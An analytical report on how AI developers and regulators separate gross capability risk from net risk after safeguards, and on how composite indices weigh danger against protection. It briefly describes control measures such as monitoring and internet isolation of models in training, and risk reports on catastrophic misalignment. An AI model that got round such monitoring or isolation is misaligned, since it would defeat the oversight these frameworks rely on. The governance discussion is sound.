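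OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sorts models into "risk tiers" numbered 1 to 3, but the tiers describe capabilities. For example, Tier 3 for cyber offence is worded nearly the same as the Critical capability threshold in the 2025 framework.

Deployment still depends on residual risk. If that risk exceeds acceptable levels, OpenAI does not deploy the model unless it adds enough mitigation. If the risk is acceptable, the company may also approve the model for continued development and internal use. OpenAI does not divide residual risk into tiers, but it makes its verdict easier to examine by allowing a safety margin, which has meant treating a model as past a threshold when testers could not rule that out. It also records why it considers the risk acceptable and what foreseeable changes would undermine that conclusion.

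The governance framework covers risks of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage, while the 2025 Preparedness Framework starts at thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. One company can therefore reach different conclusions about whether a model's risk is acceptable, depending on which harms it is assessing. The categories also differ. OpenAI removed persuasion from the Preparedness Framework in 2025, but the governance framework includes "harmful manipulation". That category has no capability tiers yet, and OpenAI thinks monitoring after release may address it better than testing beforehand.

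OpenAI has most recently moved towards safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Aviation and nuclear power already use them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. The company called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", which is fair because new capabilities make AI systems harder to analyse than aircraft.

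OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news summary of the post, a model must pass a review of both its own risks and its safeguards before each move to the next stage. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the release.

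OpenAI uses different safeguards at each stage. During research, it relies mainly on monitoring the model and isolating it from the internet, because the company does not yet trust alignment training to prevent harm by itself. When employees use a model in their daily work, the model is no longer isolated and can reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code, so OpenAI relies more on alignment, classifiers and monitoring. On public release, the company also has to deal with users who are trying to cause harm, and it adds investigations after the fact.

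Net risk depends on the deployment, so anyone publishing a single net score for a model would have to specify which stage of deployment it describes. A safety case can include this information because it covers one use at a time. But safety cases can be long and hard to compare across companies, which is a drawback for anyone who wants a rating.

### Two kinds of threshold

The Frontier Model Forum has names for the two tests that OpenAI now applies. The enabling-capability threshold, a test of gross risk, is the point at which a model's abilities could make serious harm possible if there were no safeguards. The acceptable-deployment threshold, a test of net risk, is the point at which the risk remaining after safeguards is low enough for release.

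Suppose a developer applies the tests to the three fictional models from the earlier example and sets both thresholds at 30 on the same 100-point scale.

| | Capability score | Crosses the capability threshold of 30? | Net score | Within the deployment limit of 30? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 25 | No | 20 | Yes |
| Model B | 80 | Yes | 20 | Yes |
| Model C | 50 | Yes | 25 | Yes |

The developer can release all three models. Model A would be within the limit even without safeguards, but Models B and C are within it only because their safeguards work, so they need testing, monitoring and protection from theft that Model A does not.

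The thresholds also have to be consistent with each other. If the developer set the capability threshold at 60, Model C would not cross it, and the policy would not require the safeguards that keep it under the deployment limit. Such a gap is harder to spot with real models, because the capability threshold is usually a description of what a model can do and the deployment threshold is a judgement in words, so the two can't be compared numerically.

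### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic used the two-report format before OpenAI, which acknowledged in 2025 that its reports were similar to those in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. At that time, the policy tied each capability threshold to a set of safeguards and security measures called an AI Safety Level. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied the third level because it could not rule out that the model had crossed a threshold for help with weapons. Anthropic based this decision on an uncertain estimate of the risk before safeguards, which better safeguards would not have changed.

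The third version of the policy, from February 2026, moved the emphasis to regular risk reports and dropped Anthropic's commitment to pause unilaterally. A risk report covers how models might cause harm, what they can do, which safeguards are active and how much risk Anthropic thinks there is overall. The company also describes capabilities and safeguards in system cards, the long technical documents that accompany new models.

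Risk reports state the overall risk in words rather than as a number. For example, Anthropic judged the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment to be low as of July 2026, a conclusion that the evaluation group METR has since reviewed. That rating takes safeguards into account, but the same report includes the evidence about capability. A reader who doubts the safeguards can therefore look up the capabilities they are meant to contain, though this takes far more work than reading a score.

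Google DeepMind builds its Frontier Safety Framework around Critical Capability Levels. These are levels of ability at which a model without mitigations could pose a heightened risk of severe harm, so they are defined by gross risk. The company sets alert thresholds below these levels to warn testers before a model reaches them. When a model reaches a level, the September 2025 version of the framework calls for security suited to that level and for a safety case before release. An internal governance body decides whether the safety case is adequate.

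Google DeepMind's public reports on its Gemini models state, for each category, whether the model has reached the relevant level. This result is easy to find but coarse, because "not reached" covers everything from a harmless model to one just below the level. The reports also describe mitigations, but the judgement of risk after mitigations is the decision to approve the safety case, with no overall risk level comparable to Anthropic's "low".

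| Developer | Where it states capability | Where it states safeguards | Where it states overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Capabilities Report, with results published in system cards | Safeguards Report, with a public summary for models beyond High | Residual-risk assessment in the Safeguards Report |
| Anthropic | System cards and risk reports | System cards and risk reports | Risk reports, as a judgement in words |
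| Google DeepMind | Framework reports, as levels reached or not reached | Safety case, with mitigations described in public reports | Approval or rejection of the safety case |

Other developers have adopted parts of the same pattern. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists among the shared elements that developers intend to test models without underestimating their full capabilities, and plan to halt development if dangerous capabilities arrive before suitable mitigations. A developer needs a gross figure for both. A company that tested only the safeguarded product could not tell when the model's capabilities had become too dangerous for its safeguards to handle.

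### What the EU and California require

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, from July 2025, comes closest to requiring separate reporting of risk before and after safeguards. The code is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers that sign its safety chapter send the EU's AI Office a Model Report on each of their most capable models.

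The report must compare the risk when safety and security mitigations are in place with the risk when the model is fully elicited, meaning that testers have drawn out everything it can do. It must also describe the mitigations and their limitations, and justify the conclusion that the risk is acceptable. A regulator should therefore see something close to a gross figure, a safeguard figure and a net figure for each risk. The code does not prescribe a common numerical scale, so companies may make the comparison in quite different ways.

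The code also explains the odd name of OpenAI's "risk tiers". Signatories must define tiers by model capabilities and may add other measures, such as estimates of risk. They must include at least one tier that the model has not reached.

Signatories need to publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only if doing so is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and these summaries can describe the results and mitigations at a high level. A company can therefore share its comparison of risk with and without safeguards with the AI Office without making it public.

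California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires less detail but makes more of it public. Frontier model developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework that explains how they set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, apply mitigations based on assessment results, and review both the results and the mitigations before deployment. With each new frontier model, they must publish a transparency report that summarises their assessments of catastrophic risk and the results. They must also send the state's emergency services office regular summaries of the risk from using models internally.

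SB 53 requires a developer's framework to address capabilities and mitigations separately, but its wording would allow the report on a particular model to give only a single net conclusion about risk after safeguards. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A court would have to decide whether reporting only "low" for a very capable, well-guarded model is misleading, and that case would probably be hard to win.

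### Which decisions depend on which figure

The three developers divide their decisions in much the same way, though they use different names for the parts.

| Developer | Decisions tied to the gross figure | Decisions tied to the net figure |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | Security against theft; which mitigations to build | Deployment; further development |
| OpenAI, since 2025 | Which safeguards and security a model needs; halting at Critical until standards exist | Deployment; at Critical, also development |
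| Anthropic | Which safeguards and security a model needs | Whether the overall risk is acceptable |
| Google DeepMind | Security; whether a model needs a safety case | Approval for release |

A developer uses the gross figure to decide what safeguards it needs and the net figure to check whether they are sufficient. None of the three developers could base its policy on the net figure alone, because the requirement to build safeguards would disappear as soon as the safeguards worked. If they used only the gross figure, they would have to withhold every model that crossed a threshold.

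Developers also report capability and net risk in different forms. They report capability in defined levels, which an outsider can read and, with enough access, check. They report net risk, the risk that remains after safeguards, as a judgement. OpenAI finds the risk "sufficiently" minimised, Anthropic calls it low, and Google DeepMind judges a safety case adequate. Each company applies its own standard to its own deployment, so an outsider has no common scale for ranking the three by net risk.

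## What does the study of composite indices say about netting?

Developers report net risk in words, so anyone who wants to rank models by it must first build a common scale. Statisticians have long built such scales, mostly to rank countries on qualities such as competitiveness or human development. Their standard guide is the OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008). The OECD, an economic organisation of mostly rich democracies, wrote it with the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service.

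The handbook sets out ten steps. The builder defines what the index should measure, chooses the data, fills the gaps, studies how the indicators relate to each other, puts them on a common scale, and weights and combines them. The builder then tests the result, goes back to the components, compares the index with other measures, and presents it. In a 2019 review of the field, Tasiou, Greco and colleagues found that weighting and combining attract the most criticism, and that researchers had paid less attention to testing, despite its importance.

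### Definition, data and scale

The OECD warns that "what is badly defined is likely to be badly measured". A net AI score could describe the harm a model is likely to do under its present safeguards or how well the developer manages the model, and these two need different data.

According to the OECD, a common mistake is to mix inputs with outputs. An index of innovation might add research spending to the number of new products, although only the products show how innovative a country is. In an AI index, the size of a safety team is an input and the leak rate is an output, so an index of remaining risk needs to include the leak rate.

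An index can also count the same thing twice if its indicators overlap. In the OECD's example, the share of firms using the internet and the share with a website had a correlation of 0.88, so an index containing both might have this problem. Including two similar jailbreak tests could likewise give safeguards too much weight. The OECD adds that a high correlation doesn't prove two indicators are redundant, and that whoever builds the index also has to consider what each one measures.

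Next, the builder puts the components on a common scale. A popular method, min-max scaling, gives the lowest value in the data a score of 0 and the highest a score of 100:

scaled score = 100 × (value − minimum) ÷ (maximum − minimum)

This can change the ranking. The three fictional models give an example, now with their leak rates in place of the share of attempts stopped. Model A has a capability of 25 and a leak rate of 80, Model B has 80 and 25, and Model C has 50 and 50. After min-max scaling, A scores 0 for capability and 100 for leaks, B scores 100 and 0, and C scores about 45 on both. The averages are 50, 50 and 45, so C looks safest.

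Adding a Model D with a capability of 100 and a leak rate of 50 stretches the capability scale, which lowers B's scaled capability from 100 to 73. B's average falls to 37 while C's falls only to 39, so B now looks safer than C even though neither model has changed.

Multiplying scores after min-max scaling is even worse. Of the original three models, A is the least capable and B leaks the least, so each would score zero on one measure, and the product would rate both as perfectly safe. The builder of an index can avoid both problems by fixing the ends of the scale in advance, at values that have a meaning independent of the data.

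### Weights are exchange rates

Most people read a weight as a measure of importance. In a weighted sum, it is an exchange rate. Suppose that

risk score = (weight of capability × capability) + (weight of leaks × leak rate)

If capability rises by one point, the leak rate must fall by (weight of capability ÷ weight of leaks) points to keep the score unchanged. With equal weights, it must fall by one point. If capability has a weight of two-thirds and leaks a weight of one-third, a developer can offset each extra point of capability by cutting the leak rate by two points.

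Compensability refers to trades of this kind, and a weighted sum allows them without limit. With equal weights, Models A and B tie at 52.5. With the two-to-one weights, A scores 43.3, C scores 50 and B scores 61.7.

The choice of weights can matter as much in real indices. The OECD tried several weighting methods on a United Nations index of technological achievement. Patents received 17% of the weight under factor analysis, which groups correlated indicators, and 9% under pairwise comparison, in which people compare indicators two at a time. South Korea ranked fifth under equal weights and second under pairwise comparison, which gave heavy weights to technology exports and university enrolment.

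The OECD notes that giving components equal weights is also a judgement about what each is worth, and that it can hide a lack of evidence or agreement. The OECD doesn't tell builders to give up on indices, as long as they are open about the whole process.

If experts set the weights by rating how important safeguards are compared with capability, the formula will use their ratings as exchange rates, meaning how much safeguarding offsets a given amount of capability. The experts were not asked that question. It would be better to describe pairs of models and ask which is more dangerous. The OECD describes a technique of this kind, conjoint analysis, which infers people's exchange rates from their choices between whole scenarios.

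A weighted sum also assumes that each component contributes the same amount whatever the others are. The OECD gives the example of air pollutants that together harm plants much more than the sum of their separate effects. Capability and leaks interact too, since a safeguard prevents more harm when the model is more dangerous. A formula that subtracts a fixed credit for safeguards ignores this interaction.

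### How the same models change places

The main alternative to the arithmetic mean is the geometric mean. For two components, it is the square root of their product. The OECD illustrates the difference with one country that scores 21, 1, 1 and 1 on four indicators and another that scores 6 on all four. Both have an arithmetic mean of 6. The geometric mean is 2.14 for the first country and 6 for the second.

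The geometric mean is never higher than the arithmetic mean, and for a given total it falls as the components move further apart. It therefore penalizes uneven scores when high scores are good, as in the OECD's example, but rewards them when high scores are bad.

The three AI models show what this does to a risk rating.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C | How C looks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **High is bad:** capability, leak rate | 25, 80 | 80, 25 | 50, 50 | |
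| Arithmetic mean | 52.5 | 52.5 | 50 | Safest |
| Geometric mean | 44.7 | 44.7 | 50 | Riskiest |
| **High is good:** 100 − capability, attempts stopped | 75, 20 | 20, 75 | 50, 50 | |
| Arithmetic mean | 47.5 | 47.5 | 50 | Safest |
| Geometric mean | 38.7 | 38.7 | 50 | Safest |

The bottom half of the table contains the same information as the top half, but the rater has reversed the scales, so a leak rate of 80% becomes 20% of attempts stopped. The arithmetic mean gives the same ranking either way. The geometric mean makes C the riskiest model in the top half and the safest in the bottom half.

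The geometric mean in the top half gives the same order as the multiplied scores of 20, 20 and 25 given at the start, because it is the square root of a product. So the case for multiplication depends on which way the scales run.

The direction of the scale also changes how much a developer gains from each improvement. Suppose Model B's developer can cut either its capability from 80 to 70 or its leak rate from 25 to 15. When high is bad, cutting capability lowers B's geometric mean from 44.7 to 41.8, and cutting leaks lowers it to 34.6. When high is good, cutting capability raises the mean from 38.7 to 47.4, and cutting leaks raises it only to 41.2. The developer therefore gains more from improving safeguards that are already fairly good when high is bad, but more from reducing the dangerous capability when high is good.

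Considering what the numbers could mean helps in choosing between them. If the capability score is a success rate, multiplying the two bad scores gives the number of successful misuses per 100 attempts.

Multiplying the good scores gives the share of attempts that the safeguards stop and that would have failed anyway, provided the two are independent. That share is 15 in 100 for A, 15 for B and 25 for C. C scores best because it relies less on a single obstacle to harm, whereas A relies mostly on its lack of ability and B mostly on its safeguards.

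The first calculation suits someone estimating misuse under present conditions, while the second better suits someone worried that one of the obstacles might disappear. Both directions are mathematically valid, but a rater who publishes only "geometric mean of capability and safety" hasn't told readers which of these quantities the score measures. Any net index published without a formula, such as Concordia AI's Risk Index, has the same problem.

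### The Human Development Index

In 2010 the United Nations Development Programme switched its Human Development Index from the arithmetic mean to the geometric mean. The index combines health, education and income, all scored so that high is good. Under the arithmetic mean, a high income could fully make up for short lives, whereas the geometric mean penalises a country for doing badly on any of the three.

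The economist Martin Ravallion objected to the new formula's exchange rates between components. Under an equally weighted geometric mean, an 11% rise in one component cancels out a 10% fall in another, whatever their levels. Raising a very low income score by 11% takes little money, so a poor country could make up for a fall in life expectancy with a small amount of economic growth. Defenders of the formula replied that the index measures people's opportunities and that they did not intend it to put a price on a year of life. That is a fair account of their aims, but the formula still lets income growth offset a loss of life expectancy.

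A multiplied risk score allows the same kind of trade-off. Cutting a leak rate from 2% to 1% exactly offsets a doubling of capability from 40 to 80, since 40 × 0.02 and 80 × 0.01 both equal 0.8. This is correct only if damage per success stays the same and the figures are accurate, and few testers could confidently tell a 1% leak rate from a 2% one.

### How established indices net

Three well-known indices weigh some form of protection against some form of danger. Two rate countries and one rates companies, and each uses a different formula.

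**ND-GAIN** subtracts. The University of Notre Dame's index measures how vulnerable countries are to climate change and how ready they are to put investment in adaptation to use. Chen, Noble and colleagues (2024), in *Country Index Technical Report*, give the formula:

score = (readiness − vulnerability + 1) × 50

Readiness and vulnerability both run from 0 to 1, and the rest of the formula turns the difference into a score from 0 to 100, where higher is better. On ND-GAIN's website, Finland has a readiness of 0.753 and a vulnerability of 0.276, which gives 73.9. The Marshall Islands have a readiness of 0.365 and a vulnerability of 0.573, which gives 39.6.

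One point of readiness always cancels one point of vulnerability. A country with a readiness of 0.8 and a vulnerability of 0.6 scores 60, and so does a country with 0.4 and 0.2. The first faces serious danger and is well prepared, while the second faces little danger and is poorly prepared. To separate such cases, Chen and colleagues also plot readiness against vulnerability and divide the plot into four quadrants. They describe countries high on both as having great challenges but adopting solutions, and countries low on both as having time to get ready.

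The one-for-one rate between readiness and vulnerability implies some odd rates between individual indicators. Each of the index's 36 vulnerability indicators makes up 1/36 of the vulnerability score, while a single measure of the business climate makes up a third of the readiness score. A rise of 0.1 in that measure therefore offsets a rise of 0.1 in each of 12 vulnerability indicators. This rate can arise without anyone choosing it, because it follows from averaging within groups of different sizes, a practice the OECD warns about.

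A third of the indicators in ND-GAIN's vulnerability score measure adaptive capacity, such as access to clean water and disaster preparedness, so some protection has already lowered the score before ND-GAIN subtracts it from readiness. An AI index would have the same flaw if its capability tests were run with some safeguards on.

Another criticism is that the index partly measures wealth. Chen and colleagues left out income per person because including it would penalise poor countries twice, but the scores still correlate with income. In response, ND-GAIN's *Readiness, adjusted for GDP* offers an adjusted score, which is the gap between a country's actual score and the score its income would predict. The adjusted score compares countries with others of similar wealth, so it doesn't show which are in less danger.

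**INFORM Risk** multiplies. The Joint Research Centre developed this index with United Nations agencies and other partners to identify countries at risk of a humanitarian crisis that they could not handle alone. The Joint Research Centre's *INFORM Risk Methodology* uses the cube root of a product:

risk = hazard and exposure^(1/3) × vulnerability^(1/3) × lack of coping capacity^(1/3)

Each component is scored from 0 to 10, and higher scores mean more risk. Coping capacity protects people, so INFORM scores the lack of it, much as a leak rate measures what safeguards fail to stop. If any component is zero, the risk is zero. The reasoning is that a cyclone causes no crisis if nobody lives in its path, or if the people there can withstand it.

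Japan is INFORM's version of Model B. The *JRC Statistical Audit of the INFORM Risk index* (Lagüera González and Smallenbroek, 2024) reports that Japan has the highest natural hazard score of any country in the 2024 index, 8.3. Its overall risk score is only 2.3, just below Germany and France at 2.4. The overall score is useful to an aid agency deciding where to keep emergency supplies, because Japan is unlikely to need them, but an engineer designing a bridge there needs the hazard score.

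INFORM's designers knew that when high scores are bad, a geometric mean rates uneven scores as less risky than even ones with the same arithmetic average, and they reversed this effect in the index's hazard component. That component combines natural hazards with human ones such as war. Marin-Ferrer, Vernaccini and Poljansek (2017), in *Index for Risk Management INFORM Concept and Methodology Report*, argue that a high score on either is enough to put a country in danger. They therefore invert the scores so that high is good, take the geometric mean, and invert the result. They also shift the scores to run from 1 to 10 during the calculation, which avoids zeros.

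A country that scores 9 for natural hazards and 1 for human hazards has a plain geometric mean of 3, which is lower than the 5 of a country that scores 5 on both. With INFORM's reversal, the first country gets about 6.5 and the second still gets 5.

The final formula has no such reversal. It assumes that hazard, vulnerability and lack of coping capacity must occur together, while the reversed formula assumes that natural and human hazards can each cause a crisis alone. Both choices make sense for what they combine. Under the final formula's geometric mean, a country with uneven scores comes out as less risky than a balanced country with the same total. This direction is easy to get wrong. Lagüera González and Smallenbroek write that the mean favours countries with balanced scores, which would be true if high scores were good.

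Marin-Ferrer and colleagues acknowledge that their formula doesn't model how the components affect each other. This limitation also applies to AI. In their index, measures to reduce disaster risk count towards coping capacity, but they might also reduce how many people a hazard reaches, an effect the researchers couldn't quantify. They note that governments can use the index to manage risk as its method describes it, which may differ from the actual risk.

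**Sustainalytics** subtracts a share. The company, part of the financial research firm Morningstar, rates how far environmental, social and governance problems threaten a company's value. Sustainalytics' *ESG Risk Ratings* (2024) includes a worked example for one issue. The company's exposure is 8.1. Sustainalytics judges 90% of that to be manageable, which makes 7.3, and gives the company a management score of 31.9%. Multiplying the two gives a managed risk of 2.3. Subtracting this from the exposure leaves an unmanaged risk of 5.8:

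unmanaged risk = exposure − (exposure × manageable share × management score)

Sustainalytics then adds up the unmanaged risks for all the issues that matter to the company. It calls the total a "single currency" of risk that lets investors compare a bank with an oil company.

This subtraction works like the multiplied AI score because the credit grows with the exposure. Unlike the AI score, it includes a manageable share, which ranges from 30% to 100% depending on the industry and the issue. In the example, even perfect management would leave a risk of 0.8. If raters treated 90% of AI risk as manageable, Model A would score 20.5 and Model B 26, so they would no longer tie.

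The weak point is the management score, which includes policies and management systems as well as results, so a company can earn credit for a strong written environmental policy. The OECD warns against mixing inputs and outputs in this way. Sustainalytics partly answers the objection by also measuring outcomes such as carbon emissions, and by lowering the management score when a company is involved in a scandal. But that reduction comes after the harm, which is late for a rating that investors use to judge future risk.

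| Index | What it does with protection | Value of one more point of protection |
|---|---|---|
| ND-GAIN | Subtracts vulnerability from readiness | The same at every level of vulnerability |
| INFORM Risk | Multiplies hazard, vulnerability and lack of coping capacity | Greater where hazard and vulnerability are high |
| Sustainalytics | Subtracts a share of exposure | Greater where exposure is high, with a limit on the total |

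On this point, the INFORM and Sustainalytics formulas suit AI safeguards better than ND-GAIN's. But all three report more than a net figure. ND-GAIN provides its plot, and INFORM publishes a score for each component. A sample in Sustainalytics' *ESG Risk Rating Summary Report* (2021) shows a company's exposure of 46.9 and management score of 69.0 alongside its net rating of 16.9.

The usual argument for combining indicators is also weaker here than elsewhere. In a presentation on composite indices and dashboards for Italy's national statistics institute, Mazziotta (2024) says indicators are combined because the human eye cannot see more than three dimensions. Capability and leak rate are only two, so a reader can see both on a simple plot. The argument is stronger if a rating covers cyberattacks, biology, chemistry and loss of control, which would make eight numbers per model. Even then,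 a rater could average across the four kinds of risk without netting capability against safeguards.

### Rules that refuse to trade

Some index builders don't want a good result to make up for a bad one at any exchange rate. *Methodological choices for reflecting strong sustainability in composite indices* discusses this for environmental indices, which often rest on the theory that factories and roads can replace forests and clean water only to a limited extent. The paper finds that index builders often choose methods that don't match the theory they start from. According to the OECD, neither the arithmetic nor the geometric mean is suitable if economic gains can't make up for environmental damage.

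The simplest alternative is to score each model by its worst component. A and B then get 80 and C gets 50, and reversing the scales doesn't change the order. But a model with a capability of 80 and no leaks would also get 80. Safeguards can never bring the score below the capability score under this rule, so a rater who uses it is no longer netting.

Voting methods are more elaborate. The OECD describes one that goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, an 18th-century French mathematician, in which each indicator acts as a voter. For each pair of countries, the builder counts how many indicators favour one over the other. The size of a country's lead on an indicator doesn't matter, so a huge advantage on one indicator can't offset small disadvantages on several others. Weights do express importance in this method, because they work like extra votes.

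The method can produce a cycle instead of a ranking. In one of Condorcet's examples, with 60 voters, option A beats B by 33 to 27, B beats C by 42 to 18, and C beats A by 35 to 25. Later researchers found ways to break such cycles, but these solutions take a lot of computation when there are many countries.

The method has a more basic problem when applied to netting, because there are only two votes, one based on capability and one on leaks. Among Models A, B and C, the more capable model always leaks less, so every comparison is a tie. If the rater gives capability even slightly more weight, capability decides every comparison, and the order from safest to riskiest is A, C, B. If leaks get slightly more weight, the order is B, C, A. Voting could help to combine scores for many kinds of hazard, but it can't settle how to weigh capability against safeguards.

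A rival method from the same period, by Jean-Charles de Borda, gives points for each place in a ranking, and the result can depend on which other entrants are included. The OECD reproduces an example in which four countries score 13, 12, 11 and 6. Removing the last country and recounting gives the other three 6, 7 and 8, which reverses their order. In an AI league table built this way, retiring an old, unimportant model could move the lowest-ranked of the remaining models to the top.

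The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining rankings can satisfy every reasonable condition. Anyone building a composite index therefore has to decide which flaw matters least for its purpose.

An index can also keep an average and add minimum standards. Mushkani's *Measuring What Matters* does this in an index of how much the people affected by AI can influence its development. The index averages four areas, including transparency and accountability. For purchasing and safety-critical decisions, Mushkani recommends setting a minimum for each area as well as for the total, so that a developer can't offset a lack of accountability with good documentation. A net risk score could have a similar rule, such as a maximum leak rate for any model above a certain capability.

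### Testing whether a ranking holds

Every index depends on debatable choices, so the OECD recommends varying them to see how the results change. Uncertainty analysis shows how much the scores and ranks move, and sensitivity analysis shows which choices cause most of the movement. Ideally, the builder varies every debatable choice, including the indicators, scaling, weights and formula, and publishes a range for each score.

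The INFORM audit is a good example of such a test and of its limits. Lagüera González and Smallenbroek recalculated the index 5,000 times, varying how it fills in missing data, its weights (by up to 25% in either direction), and the constant it adds to avoid zeros. Only 17 of the 191 countries moved out of their published risk class, and only nine, including Japan (2.3 to 3.3), had scores that varied by more than one point out of ten.

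Lagüera González and Smallenbroek reasonably concluded that the index is robust to these changes. But the audit used a geometric mean in every run, never an arithmetic one, and didn't test the effect of reversing the scales in the final step. Japan's wide range suggests that countries with uneven scores, which netting affects most, would be the most likely to move.

The same test on the three AI models shows that an audit of the weights alone can miss how much the ranking depends on the choice of mean. The test starts with equal weights and varies capability's share evenly between 37.5% and 62.5%, as INFORM's auditors did for pairs of components. With the arithmetic mean, C is the safest model in 36% of cases, and A and B are each safest in 32%. This near-even split is a clear warning that the ranking means little. With the geometric mean of the bad scores, C is the riskiest model in 77%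 of cases. An auditor who tested only the weights in that version might conclude that C's last place was fairly secure, although switching to the arithmetic mean could put it first.

Missing evidence adds more doubt, and Mushkani's index is unusually explicit about it. Along with an average of what is known, it includes a lower bound that treats every unknown practice as absent and an upper bound that treats them all as present. In the pilot, OpenAI scored 0.32 with evidence on about 40% of the indicators, and Anthropic scored 0.20 with evidence on about 28%. If the gaps are spread evenly, OpenAI's score could be from about 0.13 to 0.73, and Anthropic's from about 0.06 to 0.78. These ranges overlap so much that the evidence doesn't support ranking one company above the other.

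The rater compiling a net risk index would face the same choice whenever a developer kept the details of its safeguards private. If the rater treated undisclosed safeguards as absent, a secretive developer with strong safeguards would look dangerous. If the rater averaged only the disclosed results, a developer could improve its score by disclosing only its best ones.

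## What is the case for a single net number?

Many faults of composite indices come from how they are built, and a careful rater can avoid some of them by fixing the scales in advance, publishing the formula and testing the ranking. Supporters of a net figure can argue that it informs decisions, creates incentives and provides a ranking, and that gross risk is hard to define.

### Harm depends on what gets through

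A dangerous capability does no harm if nobody who would misuse it has access to it. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which grew out of a workshop of 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) treat capabilities as sources of risk, not as risks in themselves. Harm also depends on who attacks, whom they attack and how good the victim's defences are. A developer who knows only that a model can write working exploits can't tell whether releasing it would lead to ten extra break-ins a year or ten thousand. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) therefore proposes to justify releases by showing that the risk of misuse is tolerably low, either because the model lacks the capability or because mitigations prevent misuse.

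A gross score can also lead to bad decisions. A rule against releasing any model with a capability score above 30 would block Model B and allow Model A, even though both have a net score of 20.

A published net estimate would help people outside the developer make decisions. A hospital choosing a chatbot and a regulator considering whether to intervene both care about what gets past the safeguards, and few of them could test that themselves. Developers need the estimate less, because they have much better evidence when they make release decisions. OpenAI, for example, now judges residual risk without giving it a level or a number. The case for publishing a net estimate doesn't justify leaving out the gross one, which the same regulator would need in order to judge how well the developer should protect the weights.

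### Credit for safeguards

In a ranking based only on capability, Model B would score 80 whether its safeguards stopped 75% of harmful attempts or none. Safeguards cost money and sometimes block legitimate users. A developer that cared about its place in that ranking would therefore have little reason to build them, whereas a net score would reward it for doing so.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) makes a similar argument about regulation. If a regulator limits the risk and lets companies choose how to stay under the limit, companies have a continuing incentive to find cheaper and more effective safety measures.

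A separate safeguard score would also reward the effort, which weakens the argument considerably. The best reply is that a net score rewards safeguards in proportion to the danger. If Models A and B each stop another 10 in every 100 attempts, both gain 10 points on a separate safeguard scale, but the net score falls by 8 points for B and 2.5 for A, so the developer of B, the more dangerous model, has the stronger incentive to improve its safeguards.

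A developer can also lower its net score by producing a more optimistic estimate. If Model B's developer reports a leak rate of 10% when the true rate is 25%, the net score falls from 20 to 8 without making anyone safer. Koessler and colleagues warn that companies could exploit the uncertainty in risk estimates to get the results they want, "with an added veneer of plausibility".

They suggest that regulators check the estimates, or require companies to use outside assessors and give each only one part of the problem. For a biological attack, one assessor might estimate the chance of acquiring a pathogen and another the chance of releasing it, so that neither controls the total. These precautions would help, but a developer would still gain more from an underestimated leak rate when that rate directly changes its headline score.

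### One ranking

People often look at ratings because they have to choose between models, and two columns of figures don't rank them. If the rater doesn't combine the columns, readers may do it themselves, badly. Someone who sees capability scores next to the percentage of attempts stopped might subtract one from the other. That would make Model C look perfectly safe, although multiplication, which is easier to justify, makes it the riskiest of the three. It seems better for a rater who understands the formulas to do the calculation. It's unclear how many readers would do their own, but the worry is plausible.

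Readers can't answer all their questions with a single ranking. The workshop participants largely agreed that the field would need several risk models. Jackson and colleagues explain that a model for judging whether an AI system has crossed a limit should be clearest near that limit, while a model for choosing between safeguards should be accurate about how each one prevents harm. Using one model for both purposes can distort the results.

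In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) write that decision-makers would ideally have a "total risk" number to compare with the level of risk they can tolerate. The researchers have not managed to produce one. Experts could give credible estimates only for very detailed scenarios, so the researchers had to sacrifice breadth.

A rater could respond by narrowing the ranking to, for example, the risk that members of the public will use a model for cybercrime through the developer's own app during the next year. This ranking would be easier to defend, but readers could no longer use it to find out which model is safest overall, which was the purpose of a single ranking.

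### Which safeguards does gross risk leave out?

Net risk describes the situation that exists, with safeguards in place. To estimate gross risk, a rater has to imagine that some safeguards are gone and decide which ones. The model's filters are an obvious choice, but the rater could also exclude its trained refusals, the developer's identity checks, the victims' firewalls or even law enforcement.

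Researchers separate hazards from safeguards in different ways. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) defines the "pre-mitigation" assistant as a helpful-only model that answers every request. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) assumes that attackers have complete access to an AI system's dangerous capabilities, but leaves the victims' own security in place. Its figures are therefore net of the victims' security but not of the developer's safeguards.

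Koessler and colleagues describe a related problem for marginal risk, which is how much a model adds to existing risk. The baseline could be a world without AI, today's AI systems, or the systems that competitors are about to release. If every company used its competitors' expected releases as the baseline, each could justify acting recklessly by saying that the others would too.

Risk managers in other fields have a similar dispute about "inherent risk", which usually means risk before any controls. Critics point out that an office with no locks, staff checks or passwords would be in danger from almost everything, so inherent risk is high for nearly every threat and doesn't help set priorities. Jack Jones, who created the FAIR method for quantifying cyber risk, has argued that "inherent risk" should mean risk under the existing controls, and "residual risk" the risk that would remain after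 adding more. Defenders of the usual definition reply that auditors can use the gap between risk without controls and risk with them to see which controls matter most and therefore need the most testing. This reply is strong, but it works only if everyone knows which controls the inherent risk figure leaves out.

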